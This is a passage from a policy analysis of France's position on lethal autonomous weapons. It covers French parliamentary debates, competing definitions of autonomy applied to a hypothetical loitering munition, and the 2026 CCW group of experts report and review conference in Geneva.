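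France nevertheless voted in 2024 for a second General Assembly resolution, proposed by Austria and others, that set up consultations on the subject. In a written parliamentary question, *Position de la France concernant les systèmes d'armes autonomes*, Le Gall, a deputy of the left-wing party La France insoumise, asked how France would vote and whether it would accept a forum other than the CCW. The foreign ministry replied on 10 December that France had voted in favour after helping to negotiate a compromise that could win wide support. It attached the conditions that the consultations help the group of experts complete its mandate, include the states able to build the weapons, and avoid duplicating the group's work or drawing away its diplomats. The ministry feared that Russia would use a parallel process as an excuse to paralyse the Geneva talks further. The vote was thus partly meant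 to keep the New York consultations tied to the CCW. The General Assembly adopted another resolution on 1 December 2025, which Pribetich's report cites without giving France's vote.

Le Grip pointed out that a treaty without the main military powers would bind only the countries that sign it. Campaigners answer that the bans on mines and cluster munitions discouraged manufacturers and investors and stigmatised governments that did not join. The outcry over the use of cluster munitions in Ukraine supports their point about stigma, but Russia and Ukraine, neither of which had joined the ban, used them anyway. The government's position also has a weakness, because universal rules need Russia's agreement in a forum that works by consensus, and the ministry named Russia as the first of several openly obstructive states.

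France can also make commitments without a treaty. On 11 February 2025, at the Paris summit on artificial intelligence, 27 states signed a declaration on human control. They promised not to use lethal weapons that operate outside all human control and a responsible chain of command. This is the first tier of the French proposal, made as a political promise.

### Parliament's challenge in 2026

Socialist deputies tabled a resolution in May 2026 calling for a binding treaty, and Pribetich presented it to the European affairs committee on 17 June. Le Grip defended the established French line with amendments. The committee accepted her statement that the definition of lethal autonomous weapons does not cover systems with autonomy under human control. It refused to replace "effective" human control with "appropriate" control, the more flexible wording that she said France had long defended in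 Geneva. It also refused to confine work on a treaty to the CCW, and kept a call for a separate conference of like-minded states. Aurélien Saintoul of La France insoumise accused the government of hypocritically hiding behind Russia's refusals.

The foreign affairs committee considered the text on 15 July. Jean-Louis Roumégas, an Ecologist, said French doctrine was still unclear about weapons whose degree of autonomy varies with the circumstances. Saintoul blamed a second opinion from the Ethics Committee, dated 14 January 2025, for encouraging that flexibility, whereas Pribetich thought it consistent with the first. Saintoul and Roumégas also raised Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza, where officers reportedly had only seconds to check a proposed strike. The French definition excludes such software because a person formally decides, so a treaty using that definition would not cover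 some of the practices that worried deputies most.

The committee adopted the amended resolution with no votes against and twelve members present, according to the Assemblée nationale. The resolution invites the government to promote negotiations within the CCW at the November 2026 review conference, based on the group of experts' latest draft, and asks it to clarify publicly its position on autonomy in lethal weapons. Both the National Rally and Macron's party spoke in support, which was easier because the resolution keeps the government's distinction between full and partial autonomy and does not bind the government. Pribetich told the committee that the resolution would let deputies show the executive what they wanted while leaving the negotiating to diplomats.

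## Points of agreement and dispute, including the Geneva talks

Fouillet and colleagues and the French government both want people to stay at the centre of combat. That could mean a person approves every shot, or sets a machine's limits an hour before it fires. The choice affects which weapons France may use, how it responds to less scrupulous enemies, and what it can hope to get from the Geneva talks.

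### Classifying a loitering munition

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition over farmland ten kilometres square and gives it forty minutes to find a target. Its software recognises tanks and other armoured vehicles. The munition circles, finds one and dives without anyone approving the attack. It cannot leave the area, extend its time or attack any other kind of target.

On the five-level scale that Fouillet and colleagues used, flying a fixed search pattern would be only level 3, an automated task. The munition reaches level 5 because it uses its onboard sensors and computing to choose a vehicle, and it also fits their definition of an autonomous system.

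The scale has no legal consequences, but the researchers' reading of French policy would prevent France from using this munition. They took the armed forces minister's statements to mean that a human operator should decide on and validate every shot, even in fire support.

In a footnote, the researchers observed that the eleven guiding principles of 2019 also allowed a looser reading, in which a person decides to let the weapon fire by itself for a given mission. They attributed the looser reading to the United States and Russia, and the strict one to France. Almost fifteen months later, the Defence Ethics Committee adopted a position very close to the looser reading. Under its test, the munition is only partially autonomous because it cannot change the limits of its mission, so French forces may use it if commanders meet the Committee's conditions. The researchers' reading was reasonable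 in early 2020, given President Macron's words about a human green light, but it no longer describes French policy.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses a simpler test, under which a weapon is autonomous if it selects and strikes targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. This munition meets that test because the crew knows what kind of vehicle it will hit, but not which one, or exactly when and where. Being autonomous would not make it illegal. Since 2021 the ICRC has wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and setting. Armoured vehicles in open country are about the most acceptable case, though a village inside the search area could change that.

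The UN group of experts came to a similar view. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as of that December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained at the group's last session that a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if people specify only a category of targets and the system itself determines which objects in that category to engage.

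| Test | What decides the matter | Result for the munition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and definitions in Fouillet and colleagues | Whether the machine can choose by observing its surroundings | Autonomous, level 5 | None |
| French policy as they read it in 2020 | Whether a person validates the shot | No one does | France could not use it |
| Defence Ethics Committee, 2021 | Whether the weapon can change its own mission limits | Partially autonomous | France may use it, with conditions |
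| Red Cross | Whether the weapon selects and strikes targets without human intervention | Autonomous weapon | Restrictions, but no ban |
| UN group of experts | Whether it identifies, selects and engages targets without intervention | Lethal autonomous weapon | Non-binding guidance on control, testing and responsibility |

The 2020 study refers to lethal autonomous weapons "under human supervision", which was a contradiction in terms under the Committee's definition. By 2026 the phrase was compatible with UN usage and with the French government's 2024 proposal, which puts such weapons in its regulated tier. Some French politicians still use the narrower definition. Constance Le Grip's amendment of June 2026 excluded systems under human control, whereas the UN chair's explanation can include them.

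None of these labels settles the separate question of supervision. A crew that can watch the munition and call it off is supervising it, but that supervision ends if the enemy jams the radio link. The French classification would stay the same, because it depends on limits that commanders set before launch. The ICRC would be less comfortable, because it wants people to be able to step in and deactivate a weapon in time.

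The researchers did not say which kind of munition they had in mind for France. They recommended "smart" loitering munitions against enemy robots. Elsewhere they described loitering munitions as a cheap way for the artillery to strike many targets "without risk of collateral damage", but a weapon that searches an area for its own targets always carries some such risk.

### Restraint when rivals show little

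Fouillet and colleagues warn that ethics should not stop France from preparing for enemy autonomous weapons. This warning does not by itself conflict with official policy, since the Defence Ethics Committee also accepted defensive research.

But the researchers also argued that France would need its own autonomous systems to keep up. They cited American tests from 2017 in which automated systems beat Air Force pilots in simulated dogfights, and Chinese military thinkers who expect humans to be excluded from combat entirely because they react too slowly. Neither is strong evidence about land warfare, since simulated dogfights involve no civilians and the Chinese view is a prediction. The argument is more convincing for close defence, where a response is needed within seconds.

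The researchers thought such autonomy was compatible with French policy if a person delegated it within limits, for example to keep the Army's networked vehicles fighting under jamming or cyberattack. But they also described that policy as requiring a person to validate every shot, which rules such autonomy out. Their advice fits the policy the government adopted in 2021 much better, because the Committee asked for nearly the same safeguards, and it largely completes that policy.

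One idea from the Fondation's researchers, a sentry gun that fires by itself at anything beyond a front line, conflicts with the 2024 proposal by France and six other states. The proposal would ban such a gun because the gun does not try to distinguish civilians and the wounded from combatants. The ICRC would also object because the gun targets people. A weapon that reliably attacked only other robots should be acceptable under both the proposal and the ICRC's position.

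The study also contains some military arguments for restraint, but does not weigh them against its warning. It says that autonomous systems could reduce an army's contact with the local population, and some of its influence, because fewer soldiers would deploy. It also suggests that French psychological operations could portray an enemy who relied on such machines as cut off from the humanity of war. These arguments matter a good deal for the missions among civilians that French doctrine emphasises, but less for a company under attack from a swarm.

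French diplomats also appear to want France to remain free to develop autonomous weapons technology. In February 2026 Catherine Calothy, deputy director for strategic affairs, security and disarmament at the foreign ministry, told deputies that lethal autonomous weapons must respect humanitarian law and also "preserve our possibilities of development" (Assemblée nationale).

Remarks by Russia's delegate lend some support to the researchers' warning. In September he told a preparatory meeting in Geneva that these weapons had big advantages, that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript that relies partly on interpreters' English.

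### What an agreement could control

Fouillet and colleagues expected lethal autonomous weapons to spread discreetly, because most of their components are outside international control. In the annex to their study, they attributed this to the civilian industry that supplies much of the robotics and artificial intelligence, and to 3D printing, which could let armies replace parts near the front and irregular forces build machines in workshops. The researchers wanted French intelligence to track what states and armed groups were doing.

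They drew this conclusion about the threat, and mentioned a worldwide ban only in a footnote, as one of several shocks that might upset their forecasts. But the conclusion also implies limits on what a treaty could do. Inspectors could not find autonomous weapons by counting motors, cameras and processors, and the legal and illegal versions of the munition over the farmland might differ by only a few lines of software. States would instead have to agree on how they test such weapons, what missions they give them and who answers for the results.

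An arms control agreement can work even when the technology has civilian uses, as many chemicals do. Calothy told the deputies that international control of chemical weapons works. She spoke at a round table on rearmament and arms control in general, alongside Benjamin Hautecouverture of the FRS and Serge Sur, an emeritus professor of law who once helped run the UN's disarmament research institute. Sur called the 1993 chemical weapons convention the most complete arms control treaty, with very intrusive inspections and sanctions for those who resist. Inspectors can take samples of a chemical, but an army can delete or replace software before they arrive. Calothy said that no instrument exists for controlling fleets of drones, let alone their software.

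Campaigners rely more on stigma than on inspection, but the recent record of stigma is also discouraging. Calothy pointed out that the United States, Russia and China, the main producers of cluster munitions, never joined the ban on them. The Baltic states and Finland have announced that they are leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines, Poland is about to follow, and Ukraine is trying to withdraw, all because they fear Russia, which never joined the treaty. France is staying in.

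That supports the French government's preference for a forum that includes Russia. Sur's account of the Cold War shows the drawback of that choice. He said no multilateral arms control treaty was conceivable then unless Moscow and Washington had agreed beforehand. He was talking about nuclear weapons, but the same two governments have been among the most reluctant in Geneva. Calothy described a modest role for the ministry, which is to keep international forums working, as far as possible, so that France can use them when it needs them.

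### The experts' text

In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked the group of experts to formulate "elements of an instrument", by consensus and "without prejudging its nature", so the result could lead to a treaty, a political declaration or something in between. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, proposed a draft in 2024, and delegations worked on it for the rest of their 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

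In November 2025, France was among more than 40 parties that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft. By the end of the experts' March 2026 session, the number had passed 70 after a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. As the chair presented it, the text covers five matters:

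- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons;
- the application of the law of war to them;
- the "control and human judgment" that compliance with the law requires;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, so that people can understand its use and likely effects;
- responsibility and accountability.

Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise this judgment and control "directly or indirectly". The wording allows for a commander who sets limits and then lets the munition choose its target, so it suits the French approach.

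The final bargaining weakened the text. In its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had welcomed the July draft as capturing much of the group's discussions. The secretariat circulated a revised draft on 3 September, the day before adoption, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control.

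France's delegate was more satisfied, telling the September meeting that the report confirmed the two-tier approach of clear prohibitions and regulation. But the delegate listed subjects that the text left out: legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, the technical features of tests, and how to make accountability work in practice. Control over mission parameters is France's own criterion for full autonomy. France had promoted it for five years and wanted it to mark the boundary between the two tiers, but the text did not adopt it.

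The United States had also wanted more time to discuss when and how to review modified weapons. Its delegate praised the new characterisation and asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions and specialist subgroups. That might produce better rules, but it would also delay any treaty while armies keep buying the weapons.

### The review conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the seventh review conference endorse their text and decide, by consensus, how the work should continue. Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama wanted a mandate to negotiate. India preferred further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Russia wanted a new mandate for the group as a "forum for discussions". Panama's delegate suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat itself.

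France stood between the two camps. Its delegate said in September that the new mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but acknowledged that others disagreed and offered to work on wording everyone could accept.

In September the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded delegates that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had jointly called the conference the clearest path to negotiations on a binding instrument. At the same session Russia used the leverage that consensus gives a single state. Its delegate agreed to the rules of procedure only on the understanding that NGOs would make no accusations against governments, and said the decision would otherwise be void, according to the United Nations transcript.

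The conference opened on 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. On 18 November, the ICRC urged governments to act at once to preserve meaningful human control (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention has 128 parties.

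The Geneva talks ran through the last night and ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The Guardian attributed the failure to go further to Russian objections. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a swissinfo report that names the United States among the opponents of a treaty mandate. An AFP story, The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), describes both countries as reluctant; either could have blocked the mandate alone.

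The foreign ministry of Switzerland, which had chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots, which had wanted a treaty, called it disappointing and the lowest common denominator. The parties moved from listing the elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself. They left open whether it would be legally binding and kept the consensus rule, so the states that refused a treaty mandate in November can block a treaty later.

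France got a mandate within the range that its delegate had said in September it could accept. The year's results also give some support to France's case for staying with the CCW. The United States, Russia, China and India all accepted a common description of these weapons, which a treaty among like-minded states would not have achieved. The campaigners can reply that nearly a hundred governments wanted binding rules and did not even get a promise to negotiate them.

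Article 8 of the convention may offer another way to start negotiations within it. Panama's delegate drew attention to this option in September, and a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore mentions it. The UN must convene a conference on a proposed protocol if a majority of the parties, numbering at least 18, agrees. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. The procedure could therefore get round a veto on opening negotiations, but a state could probably still block the resulting protocol.
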